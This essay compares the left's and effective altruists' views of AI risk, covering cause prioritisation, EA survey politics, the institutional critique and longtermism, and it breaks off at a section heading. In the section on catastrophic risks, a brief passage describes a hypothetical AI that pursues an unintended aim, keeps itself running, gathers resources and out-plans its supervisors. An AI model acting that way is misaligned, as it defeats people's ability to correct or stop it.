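# The political left and effective altruism on the risks from AI: where they agree, where they conflict and how they might work together

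## Effective altruists, the left and the risks from AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began around 2010, whose members use evidence and expected-value reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The political left, which here means socialists, progressives and the labour movement, is far older and larger. Effective altruists were among the first to fund research on whether advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The left became interested in AI mostly through concerns about jobs, corporate power, discrimination and democracy. The two groups share several opponents but don't much trust each other. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes a former Biden administration official who told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as almost as left-wing as the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren,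 while in Washington "on the left they think EAs are the devil."

### What effective altruism is and how it picks causes

In *Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Will MacAskill defines the movement he co-founded as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then acting on the answer. On this definition EA is a project rather than a creed, so someone can take part without being a utilitarian or holding any particular view of capitalism.

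Effective altruism took shape among scholars at Oxford and has no leader. According to *What is effective altruism?*, an introduction on the movement's forum, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply its ideas, and their projects have included funding 200 million malaria nets, campaigning for pandemic policy and studying the future of AI. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits the movement with saving about 340,000 lives, mostly those of young children in poor countries. That figure is an estimate by GiveWell, the charity evaluator that directed the donations. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, concedes that AI safety gets the most emphasis at present. But he calls it "false to say EA is AI safety" and adds that global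 health and development has received much more money for many years.

How did a movement of malaria nets come to worry about AI at all? Much of the answer lies in its method for comparing problems. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a guide from the movement's best-known careers organisation, tells readers to look for problems that are big in scale (how many people does it affect, how badly, for how long?), neglected (how many people and resources are already on it?) and solvable, which effective altruists also call tractable. These are factors in a single product:

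good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The terms on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the units cancel. Neglectedness matters because a million dollars increases a tiny field's funding by a much larger proportion than a big field's.

In 2016, 80,000 Hours scored ten problems this way on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors. AI risk came first. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that, under the baseline assumptions, it was over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, which came last. A tenfold lead on each of the three factors produces a gap of about that size. The ranking is therefore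 fragile, because errors of two points in AI's favour on each factor would erase the gap. 80,000 Hours did let readers change the assumptions and see how the results changed. AI risk also becomes less neglected as its neglectedness attracts funding.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the movement's main funder, Open Philanthropy, was unconvinced at first. In 2012 he published a cutting critique of the Singularity Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about superhuman AI. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces how views then changed. Extinction would prevent all future flourishing as well as kill everyone now alive, so effective altruists who gave weight to future generations made it a higher priority. By 2019 the movement's leading thinkers regarded rogue AI as the most pressing threat of the century. The underlying view, called longtermism, is that improving the long-run future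 is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch, in a position paper critical of the whole approach, counts $336 million from Open Philanthropy for safety research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

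### How advanced AI could be catastrophic

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause: malicious use, races between companies or states, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AI systems. Races and accidents are perhaps better seen as conditions that make the other outcomes more likely. That leaves misuse and loss of control. Concentration of power deserves separate treatment as a third risk because the left cares about it most.

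Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. Developers train a modern model instead of writing its behaviour line by line. A program adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers until its outputs score well. A model can score well yet have learned an aim its makers did not intend, and nobody can yet reliably work out the aim from the numbers. Almost any aim gives a capable system a reason to keep running and gather resources. If it could also out-plan its supervisors, they might discover the unintended aim too late to fix it. Some researchers who fear this argue, in The Public's Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, that the machine-learning methods behind ChatGPT have made alignment harder.

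Misuse occurs when an AI does what its user wants and the user wants to do harm. A capable model might help a small group design a pathogen or attack a power grid, which once took a staff of specialists. Solving the problem of control would not prevent misuse, and a perfectly obedient model might even make it worse.

Rulers and companies have always needed other people's cooperation, which limits their power. Soldiers can refuse an order, clerks can leak and workers can strike. AI that does their jobs weakens this check, and a small group might then hold on to power without anyone's consent. MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists human power concentration among the neglected problems that EA should take up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) On the other side, the article in Transformer treats loss of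 control as a natural extension of power concentration and job displacement. These risks are connected, but only loosely. Mass unemployment would remove people from the positions that give them leverage, but it would not by itself put machines in charge.

### AI safety is wider than effective altruism

AI safety is the field and movement concerned mainly with these catastrophic risks. It is distinct from EA, but outsiders tend to conflate them because EA supplied much of AI safety's early talent and money, and the two movements still share donors and conferences.

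Dan Hendrycks, lead author of the overview of catastrophic risks and head of the Center for AI Safety, warns of extinction and also attacks EA. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argues that the utilitarian outlook common among effective altruists at AI companies could lead them to accept humanity's replacement by happier machines, and he calls their influence an "insider threat". Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants "humanists" to take over the campaign against AI risk. The worry also extends beyond campaigners. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment",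 and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. A 10% answer on a questionnaire is only a rough guess, but it is hard to attribute that many such guesses to EA.

Being an effective altruist, working on AI safety and expecting AI to kill everyone do not always go together. Olvera reports that many effective altruists, including some who work on AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on an EA forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety.

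### The parts of the left

Socialists want to replace capitalism, or at least to take large parts of the economy out of private hands. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who describes himself as a socialist and broadly persuaded by EA, says in Clearer Thinking's *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024) that anti-capitalism is "almost an axiom" of being a leftist, whereas effective altruists don't start from that commitment. Socialists disagree about what should replace capitalism. Some want the state to own whole industries, others want worker cooperatives that compete in markets, and others would settle for workers on company boards, as in Germany. They want AI policy to shift control of the technology, and the income from it, from investors to workers or the public.

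Progressives mostly want to restrain companies rather than abolish them. On AI, they call for binding regulation, antitrust enforcement and limits on surveillance. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has been looking for common ground on surveillance with libertarian lawmakers on the right.

Trade unions want to protect jobs and pay and to have a say in how employers use AI, but they have no single position. *AI Factions*, Kate Gage's guide for the American nonprofit Higher Ground Institute, reports that the building trades support data centre construction, which brings them work, and oppose a moratorium. Two unions of teachers and professors help to fund the Guardrails Alliance, a campaign group that opposes candidates backed by the AI industry. Actors and screenwriters are fighting separately over consent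 and payment for the use of their work to train models. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has not brought these positions together.

The field of AI ethics is concerned mainly with bias, surveillance, exploitation of workers and corporate concentration. Many of its scholars lean left and want enforceable rules against harms that AI does now. The field's sharpest criticism of EA came from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), she charged that EA was driving the research agenda and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. The names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are misleading, because concern for future people is also an ethical position and a biased hiring system is unsafe for the applicants it rejects.

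### Six factions and their vocabulary

The later edition of the same guide, Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, divides American AI politics into six camps.

| Faction | What it wants or believes | Where its weight comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tech right | AI means abundance; regulation protects incumbents and helps China; one federal law should override the states | Venture capital, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, access to the White House |
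| AI safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the companies building it need binding rules now | Money from Anthropic and its staff, standing with experts |
| AI ethics | Bias and discrimination come first | Influence on policy, with no campaign money |
| AI populists | The problem is who controls AI, not the technology | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors |
| MAGA populists | Big Tech threatens families, children and workers | Trump's own voters |
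| Pragmatists | Getting bills written | Work on the text of laws, not on campaigns |

Effective altruists are only part of the AI safety camp. The camp is divided between Yudkowsky's allies, who would shut down frontier development altogether, and the circle around Coefficient Giving and Anthropic. The left falls mainly into the AI ethics and AI populist camps, though the building trades do not fit into any camp. As Gage describes them, the populists see surveillance, deepfakes and job loss both as real grievances and as a way to organise people behind larger demands about wealth and power. Their main tactic is campaigning to halt data centre construction, though some of them think this is the wrong fight.

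MAGA populists are unexpectedly close to the left on AI. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies urged the president to listen to child-safety campaigners, religious Americans and workers instead of an adviser from Big Tech.

These groups overlap. The Guardrails Alliance, which Gage counts as populist, draws on AI-industry employees as well as teachers. The classification is also recent. Only three years earlier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders listed just three groups: people afraid of far-future catastrophe, people alarmed by present harms, and people who put profit or national security first. The two kinds of populist, missing from that list, appeared once AI became an issue that could win votes.

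The map is useful for comparing EA with the left because it includes a short list of words that change meaning from camp to camp. "Safety" means preventing extinction to the AI safety camp, preventing bias and discrimination to AI ethics, and protecting children to MAGA populists, while the tech right sees it as a disguised attempt by big companies to capture their regulators. AI populists use "democratize AI" to mean public ownership and access, whereas the venture capital firm a16z uses it to mean deregulated open-source models. "Accountability" is the awkward one for any alliance, because AI safety advocates mean testing models for dangerous abilities and AI populists mean antitrust cases and subpoenas. Both could sign a statement calling for accountable AI and then ask Congress for quite different laws.

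### Timeline

- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which takes the fear of existential risk from AI to the best-seller lists and, by Transformer's account, partly motivates the founding of OpenAI.
- March 2023: Elon Musk and others call for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, in an open letter that the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not sign, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) notes.
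- January 2024: Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) puts the case for taking extinction seriously to the readers of a socialist magazine.
- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, with Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren on the same side as Steve Bannon.
- February 2026: Sanders meets Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the authors of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at their institute in Berkeley.
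- September 2026: The Trump administration turns on EA by name, and the Defense Department posts the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", which Scribner reports.
- November 2026: In the month of the first midterm elections to draw heavy spending by AI campaign groups, Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that the movement's money increasingly ends up with other effective altruists.

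## The politics of effective altruists and the dispute over systemic change

Most effective altruists place themselves on the left, although many socialists regard the movement as the philanthropic arm of Silicon Valley. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, surveyed 2,078 people for the 2024 EA Survey. About 70% described themselves as left or centre-left, 11.9% as centrist, 7.3% as libertarian and 4.5% as right or centre-right.

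But "left of centre" combines two survey answers, "left" and "centre-left". Between 2022 and 2024 the share of respondents choosing "left" fell, while the share choosing "centre-left" continued its years-long rise. The number of respondents also fell, by about 40%, and one reader guessed that leftists had quit after the movement's scandals. David Moss, who co-wrote the survey report, tested this guess by using accounts and email addresses to match people's answers in the two years.

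| Answer in 2022 | Missing from the 2024 data | Followed to 2024 | Same answer in 2024 | Commonest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77% | 228 people | 68% | 27% to centre-left |
| Centre-left | 73% | 292 people | 84% | 11% to centre |
| Centre | 74% | 54 people | 85% | 6% each to centre-right and libertarian |

Of the 228 people who had answered "left" and whom Moss could follow, 61 now answered "centre-left". Only seven of the 292 who had answered "centre-left" switched to "left". People on the left were also slightly more likely to be missing from the later data, a group that includes anyone who skipped the survey or changed email address. This may account for some of the fall, but switching seems to account for more. The 2022 figure for "left" was unusually high compared with earlier years, so part of the drop may be a return to normal. Some people could also have stopped using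 the label without changing their opinions.

Rethink Priorities can't say how well its respondents represent effective altruists as a whole, because nobody has a list of the movement's members from which to draw a random sample. It suspects that less involved people answer less often. The respondents were 69% men and 75% white, with a median age of 31, and almost 80% of those who named a university had attended one in the world's top 200.

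The data are also getting old. Rethink Priorities was still publishing findings from the 2024 survey in 2026, and no later survey seems to have appeared. The answers therefore predate the Trump administration's attacks on the movement and most of the campaign spending on AI.

Effective altruists also disagree about AI. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports that about 70% of respondents rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, but about 70% gave the same rating to global health and poverty. The most involved members put AI higher, and the less involved leaned towards poverty and climate change. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a smaller 2024 survey, in which some 250 people who worked at least five hours a week on an EA cause rated AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. About 30%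 of them welcomed the movement's shift towards the long-run future and about 35% did not, though they had expected their peers to be keener. Moss objected that in his much larger sample the most active people favour AI, and that asking how promising a cause is differs from asking where the money should go. That seems right, and it may partly reconcile the results, since someone can think AI vitally important but already well funded.

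### Left of centre, but liberal

Ozy Brennan, an effective altruist who writes about the movement, thinks the survey results, which show a left-wing movement, obscure how its members differ from many people on the left. Brennan describes effective altruists as liberals in the philosophical sense, who value civil liberties, private property, the rule of law and democracy. Brennan says they apply these principles more consistently than most people do, for example by holding that even an evil man should stay out of prison unless the state can prove his guilt.

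Effective altruists also take their ideas about society much more from economics than from sociology, anthropology or political science. They would rather cut emissions by taxing carbon than by banning petrol cars. They want cities with high rents to allow more building, whereas many socialists would start with public housing. They prefer cash to welfare in kind and free trade to tariffs. Someone with these opinions can honestly identify as centre-left and still oppose a union that wants tariffs to protect its members' jobs.

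Brennan describes effective altruists' way of working as technocratic and incremental. They are more comfortable in think tanks and the civil service than in campaigns that need the support of poorer and less educated people. They prefer small, reversible changes, such as cutting the minimum plot size for a house, and distrust proposals like ending capitalism, partly because they think the world is improving and fear wrecking whatever is improving it. The same caution lies behind their warnings of upheaval from AI, which might change everything too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake.

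This is one insider's description, and the survey, which has only one question on politics and none on carbon taxes or housing, can't confirm much of it. Some of the movement's behaviour doesn't match the description either. Effective altruists strongly supported covid lockdowns, which were not incremental, and many of them back campaigns that press companies to treat farm animals better.

### When a company fights a safety law

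Brennan distinguishes two pictures of politics. In mistake theory, people want roughly the same things and disagree about what works, so better evidence should bring them together. In conflict theory, groups want incompatible things, and politics decides which group gets its way. Brennan thinks that both are sometimes true and that most effective altruists would say so if pressed. At a gut level, however, they treat conflict theory as the bad one, a habit of people who misrepresent their opponents and hate outsiders. Socialists, by contrast, tend to start from a conflict between those who own companies and those who work for them.

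Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require AI companies to submit their most capable models to outside testers and let a regulator block the release of any model that fails. One company spends heavily to defeat the bill. It argues that the tests are unreliable, that delay will help less careful rivals abroad and that the rules will be obsolete within a year.

A mistake theorist takes these arguments at face value, and any of them could be true. The remedy is then to fund better tests, publish the results and redraft the bill. A conflict theorist looks at the company's incentives. The company would lose money from a delay, whereas strangers would suffer most of the harm from a disaster, so its owners could gain from a release that is bad for everyone else even if they had all their facts right. More evidence wouldn't change that, so the remedy is to pressure politicians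 not to oppose the bill, through votes, strikes or money spent in support of it.

Legislators could check which explanation fits better by rewriting the bill to use only the tests the company's own engineers rely on. If the company was worried about unreliable tests, it should soften its opposition. If it finds a new objection to every draft and accepts only the versions without penalties, its interests explain its conduct better than its beliefs do. Real cases will often be less clear, because people whose pay depends on a release can sincerely persuade themselves that the tests are worthless.

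Each movement is prone to its own mistake in this case. Effective altruists may rely on research to win a lobbying fight. The left may assume that every objection is a cover for greed and so pass a law with bad tests, which would protect nobody even if the company strongly opposed it.

### The institutional critique

The left's best-known complaint about effective altruism is that it neglects the political and economic institutions that cause the harms it treats. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, made the case in 2015, in a review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the *London Review of Books*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

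1. Much of the world's misery has deep institutional sources, among them trade and finance, debt, war, imperialism, racial and gender subordination and the exploitation of labour.
2. Effective altruists ask what one more person or one more pound would add if everyone else carried on as usual.
3. That question has usable answers for contained projects such as distributing bed nets, and hardly any for the reorganisation of a society.
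4. Effective altruists therefore treat symptoms and leave the sources alone.
5. Anyone who wants to do the most good has to deal with the sources.

If all five premises hold, effective altruism fails by its own standard. Srinivasan judged that the movement had so far been conservative.

Srinivasan's account of MacAskill's method shows why she found it so limiting to ask what one more person would add. MacAskill measured benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. On his scale a year of blindness counts as 0.4, so curing a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70 adds 0.6 × 50 = 30 QALYs. He then asked what would have happened anyway. A doctor in a poor country might save 300 lives over a career, but someone else would have saved most of them if she hadn't taken the job. A financier who gave $50,000 a year for 40 years to a malaria charity,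 at MacAskill's estimate of $3,400 per life, would save about 580 people who would otherwise have died. These sums are sensible enough for one person choosing a career, but they hold constant the hospital system, the bank and the poverty, which Srinivasan wanted to discuss.

She conceded that the method could at least be applied to conventional politics. MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to enter politics by estimating her chance of reaching Parliament at one in thirty and the expected value of running at £8 million. Effective altruism might even "turn out to support anti-capitalist revolution", she wrote, and Friedrich Engels had in effect earned to give when he worked at a Manchester mill to support Karl Marx. But she doubted the inputs, because working out the value of becoming a revolutionary would require estimating the probability and value of a world unlike any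 that has existed.

Srinivasan's review used AI to show that effective altruists' calculations could also flatter the people who made them. She described a conference at Google's headquarters, dominated by talk of existential risk, where multiplying an immense number of possible future people by a minute chance of saving them made work on computers more valuable than malaria nets. Given the odds that AI researchers now report, the case for worrying no longer depends on minute probabilities, but her suspicion that technologists enjoy hearing how much their work matters is as reasonable as it was then.

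Effective altruists took the review fairly well. *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, a post on the movement's forum, called it some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time and added that Srinivasan had talked at length with MacAskill before publishing.

### Would the same method support a revolution?

Philosophers sympathetic to the movement have mostly accepted Srinivasan's concession and tried to show that it answers the complaint. Berkey (2017) points out in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* that effective altruists are already committed to reforming an institution if doing so would do more good than buying bed nets. That leaves a factual dispute over which reform to pursue, what it would cost and how likely it is to succeed. Berkey agrees that collective action matters, but a single person often can't be sure that enough others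 will join in to make the effort worthwhile.

*Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (Freiman, 2025), the newest defence, illustrates that worry with a story in which hundreds of children are drowning in a lake while the townspeople build a fence around it. You can help build the fence, which will make no difference because there are either enough builders without you or too few even with you, or you can be a lifeguard and save several children. Freiman thinks choosing the fence is plainly wrong. He argues that, in the same way, the money and time people set aside for helping others should go to effective charities unless politics would do more good.

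Freiman quotes the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen in support of part of this. Cohen thought it "grotesque" to refuse help to the poor on the grounds that the real evil was the system that made them poor. Few socialists would disagree, and Freiman doesn't know of anyone who wants all charity to stop until the revolution.

The lake story proves less than it seems to, because it leaves out the builder whose help makes the difference between too few and enough. Usually nobody knows in advance who that will be. Effective altruists normally deal with such uncertainty by multiplying the value of an outcome by the chance of bringing it about. If a reform would save a million lives and your year of campaigning has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, the year saves ten lives on average, more than a lifeguard who saves five. At odds of 1 in 10 million, it saves a tenth of a life on average,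 and you would do more good as the lifeguard. So the choice depends on the odds, and neither Freiman nor the socialists have good figures for them.

Freiman also discusses an example from the philosopher Alexander Dietz involving two donors. Each can lift one person out of poverty through GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, or they can jointly fund a campaign to relax immigration limits, which would enrich millions but fails unless both contribute. Freiman expects each donor to choose GiveDirectly unless they have some assurance that the other will fund the campaign. But if a million people would gain, a donor who maximises expected good should back the campaign if there is even a two-in-a-million chance that the other donor will.

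Coordination gets much harder when a campaign needs thousands of donors. Freiman suggests a contract under which donors pledge, say, $5,000 each and the organiser collects only if the pledges reach $10 million. Otherwise, donors keep their money and receive a $200 bonus. Trade unionists have long used strike ballots to deal with a similar problem, since a ballot shows members whether enough of their colleagues will walk out with them.

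Critics of capitalism also have to show that their alternative works. GiveWell's donors have given $2 billion, which by Freiman's figures is enough to save more than 200,000 lives, and he asks for evidence that anti-capitalist politics would have done more with the money. Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist, had asked a milder version of the question in *Anti-Capitalist Effective Altruism* (2015), a reply to an article in Jacobin. Kaufman agreed that the article had shown that the poor suffer under capitalism, but he asked how a socialist who wanted to improve the world should spend their time or money.

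The question is fair, and "build a movement" is too vague an answer. *Charity vs. revolution* (Syme, 2019) rejects the charge that socialists are generally vague and the suggestion that they talk about the system to excuse themselves from giving. It also restates the critics' case, including the claim that effective altruists underestimate what individuals can contribute to systemic change. Freiman's version of the question is also less even-handed than it looks. He tells the individual that one person's effort changes nothing, but then asks what the whole $2 billion would have achieved, and that sum could pay for a lot of fence.

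Kissel (2017), in *Effective altruism and anti-capitalism*, tries to reconcile the two camps. He finds similarities between effective altruist theory and some Marxist writing, and argues that each side needs the other. In his view, effective altruists will achieve less of what they want if they ignore how capitalism restricts the good people can do, and anti-capitalists risk failing altogether if they neglect to compare strategies. *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, a more recent article in *Moral Philosophy and Politics*, addresses Srinivasan's remark about revolution and argues that concern for long-term welfare supports a weak form of anti-capitalism.

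The reconciliation therefore works in principle, but it may comfort socialists less than Kissel hopes, because a method open to any reform is also open to ones they would hate. When Freiman considers which policies would help future generations, his examples include faster growth through lower welfare spending, replacing Social Security (the American state pension) with real saving, and leaving drug prices uncapped. He thinks voters would never accept them. An effective altruist and a socialist could agree that institutions matter more than charity and still campaign for opposing policies.

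### What can be counted

Even if the method is neutral in principle, people who must justify their spending with numbers may favour whatever is easiest to count. The philosopher Alice Crary describes this among animal advocates in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021). On her account, effective altruist funding has led to cuts for organisations that score badly and pushed others to change their missions to suit the metrics. She says many of those who object keep quiet for fear of losing donors. If she is right, the bias is hard to detect from inside the movement, because many of the groups best placed to report it don't speak up.

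AI safety is a counterexample to the claim that effective altruists only support what they can measure. Open Philanthropy funded it heavily, even though no controlled trial can test whether safety research reduces the risk to the world, and the scores that put AI at the top of 80,000 Hours' list were informed guesses.

But this defence invites another objection, that if a guess is good enough for AI, it may also be good enough for worker ownership or the cancellation of poor countries' debts. Effective altruists might answer that many people already work on changing capitalism and that nobody knows how to replace it. Both points are reasonable, but they rest on judgement rather than measurement, and the people judging are mostly those Brennan describes, who trust economists and distrust large changes to society. I expect trade unionists would score the same causes quite differently, even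 on the same criteria.

### Does regulating AI answer the critique?

In 2015 Srinivasan wrote that the movement's favoured solution to AI risk was more money for AI research. By the time Brennan wrote, AI policy and governance was the top-ranked career path at 80,000 Hours. People who follow it are trying to write rules for some of the world's most powerful companies, which is institutional change in the ordinary sense.

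The lake story helps to explain how they got there. A donor who worries about malaria can save one child at a time, as a lifeguard saves swimmers, but no charity can rescue people one by one from extinction or a loss of control over AI. Someone who fears either outcome has to work on the technology itself or on the institutions that govern it. On AI, at least, Srinivasan was wrong to think that effective altruists' reasoning would keep them to small, contained projects.

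She also complained that the movement didn't try to understand power "except to better align itself with it", and the record on this is more mixed. Brennan's examples of the movement's proposals on AI include educating decision-makers and a treaty on dividing up resources beyond the solar system. Neither would take anything away from a company today. A law requiring safety tests leaves the same shareholders owning the same models, and a socialist could fairly say that effective altruists have found the one institutional problem they can work on without challenging capitalism.

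Regulation can shift power even when ownership stays the same. If a regulator can stop the release of a model, the owners no longer have sole control over a decision worth billions of dollars. A voluntary pledge leaves that control with them. So the answer to Srinivasan depends heavily on whether the laws that effective altruists support would bind companies in practice.

The two movements would disagree about a measure that weakened AI companies without making their models safer. If a government proposed to break up the leading AI developer, many on the left would support that for its own sake. An effective altruist would want to know how the breakup would affect the risk from AI, and might well oppose it if three companies racing each other seemed more dangerous than one.

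## Equal concern for strangers, future people and machines

Effective altruists and most of the left agree that a stranger on another continent matters as much as a neighbour, but for different reasons. The effective altruists' reasons come largely from the philosopher Peter Singer. In 1972 he argued that someone who would muddy their clothes to save a child drowning in a pond should also give money to save a child starving far away. This is an argument from impartial benevolence, in which the duty to help comes from the child's need, however far away the child is. On the left, concern for foreigners has more often taken the form of solidarity. On this view, workers in different countries should back each other because they face the same employers and the same rules of trade, and anyone who profits from a stranger's cheap labour owes her more than sympathy.

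An effective altruist and a socialist would ask different questions about a woman in Nairobi whose job is to label violent text so that a chatbot will learn to avoid it. The effective altruist would ask how badly off she is and how much a given sum would help her, and might well decide that the money would do more for a child at risk of malaria. The socialist would ask who sets her pay, and would probably support her union even if she earns more than most of her neighbours. Neither thinks she counts for less because she is Kenyan, but the socialist thinks that someone has wronged her, which gives her a claim against particular people that the child may not have.

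Benevolence also extends further than solidarity. It requires only a being whose life can go well or badly, so effective altruists readily extended it to farm animals, then to people who might live thousands of years from now, and recently to computer programs. Solidarity holds between people who can, at least in principle, act together, so it doesn't reach people in the distant future. The left does care about future people, above all in climate politics, but it needs an argument other than solidarity to explain why.

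### The argument for longtermism

When longtermists apply their view to extinction, their argument runs as follows:

1. People who will live later matter as much as people alive now.
2. If humanity survives, vastly more people could live later than are alive now.
3. It is bad if people who would have had good lives never get to exist.
4. We live at an unusually dangerous time, when our actions can change the odds of survival.
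5. So reducing the risk of extinction is a key moral priority.

In 2022, Jacobin's *The Socialist Case for Longtermism* defended the first two premises to socialist readers. If humans last as long as a typical mammalian species, we have about 700,000 years left, and the earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. A population of 8 billion people who each live for 80 years has 100 million births a year. At that rate, 70 trillion people would be born in 700,000 years and 10 quadrillion (10^16) in 100 million years. These totals depend on assumptions about what could happen and are not forecasts, but even the smaller one is almost 9,000 times the present population.

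To support the first premise, Jacobin borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If you break a bottle in the woods and the glass cuts a girl a hundred years from now, her not existing yet is no excuse. Socialists want to take power from a ruling class and give it to the majority, and the living hold power over future people, a far larger group who cannot vote, organise or fight back.

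The example is convincing, but it supports only the first premise, because the girl in the woods will exist and be hurt. If humanity went extinct, a girl who would have been born afterwards would never exist to be hurt, so counting her absence as a loss requires the third premise. Alice Crary, the philosopher who criticised effective altruists' metrics, treats that premise as one of the two claims that set longtermists apart in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). The opposing view, known as the intuition of neutrality, is that how well people's lives go matters, but how many people there are does not.

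Each view has awkward results. If you reject neutrality and add up wellbeing, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion". But few people are consistently neutral. Most of us think there is a reason not to have a child whose life would be nothing but agony, and it is hard to explain why misery counts against creating a life if happiness doesn't count in favour of it.

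A socialist can reject the third premise and still care a great deal about the long run. If a few owners used AI to make their rule permanent, everyone born afterwards would live under it, however many there were.

Singer himself doubts the fourth premise. Crary quotes him as saying that if we do live at a turning point, helping people to escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to push things the right way as almost anything else, and if we don't, it will still have done good. The second claim is hard to dispute, but the first is less convincing for AI, because if dangerous systems could arrive within ten years, a child who starts school today could still be in school when they do.

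A 2022 article in Salon, otherwise a fierce attack on longtermism, separates the "moderate" kind that MacAskill defends from a "radical" kind. A moderate can treat the far future as one priority among several. Most of the left's objections are to people who think the far future outweighs everything else.

### What Crary thinks the sums leave out

Crary objects mainly to longtermists' method. She argues that they judge wellbeing from an abstract "point of view of the universe", which lets them compare people across continents and millennia but keeps them from seeing injustice. Someone who looks only at wellbeing can learn that a dispossessed people is poor, but not that anyone took their land, which laws keep it from them or who ought to give it back. Some effective altruists answer that they can use history and sociology too. Crary thinks this answer fails, because they can compare wellbeing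 this way only if they first leave out the history that makes a situation unjust.

She is right that adding up wellbeing is a poor way to work out who owes what to whom. That doesn't make future people's wellbeing unimportant, or mean that nobody should count deaths. Someone who believes in reparations still has good reason to prevent a disaster that would kill both the people who owe them and the people who are owed them.

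Crary's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that longtermists treat disasters as minor if humanity would survive them. Suppose a catastrophe kills nine people in ten, or 7.2 billion of 8 billion, and the survivors eventually rebuild. Extinction would be about 11% worse if you count only people now alive, but more than a million times worse if you also count 10^16 future people. Crary finds this way of thinking in the books on longtermism by MacAskill and Toby Ord, the other Oxford philosopher who founded effective altruism. Both men ask whether climate change would end humanity or "only" kill billions, and MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive fifteen degrees of warming. She points out that warming is already killing and uprooting people, and that most of the harm falls on Indigenous and other non-white people whom earlier injustices left exposed.

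Longtermists can reply that a catastrophe on that scale might well prevent any recovery. Ord argues that environmental damage could destabilise politics and so make other dangers more likely. Crary reasonably asks why that should make environmental damage less urgent. She accepts that longtermists often say they are uncertain which moral theory is right, and that some of them oppose extreme measures. But she thinks they have few safeguards against someone who would let millions die now for a slightly better chance of a vast future.

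One of her examples should worry anyone who relies on impartial benevolence to protect the poor. A well-placed young longtermist, whom she doesn't name in the text, argued that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more for humanity's future because people there are generally more innovative and productive. Someone can start from equal concern for everyone, born and unborn, and still end up ranking living people by their economic usefulness. Someone whose egalitarianism comes from solidarity would reject the argument at once. An effective altruist could reject it too, but only by disputing the facts or by adding a principle beyond maximizing total welfare.

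In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues take a position that much of the left could probably accept. They agree that the trillions of people who may live in the future count, but they want to start by ensuring that people living now can lead minimally good lives and by reducing global inequalities of wealth and power. They use this to argue against dwelling on extinction. But putting living people first could equally be a reason to fear extinction, since anyone AI kills in the next ten or twenty years is probably alive today.

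### TESCREAL and the uses of a family tree

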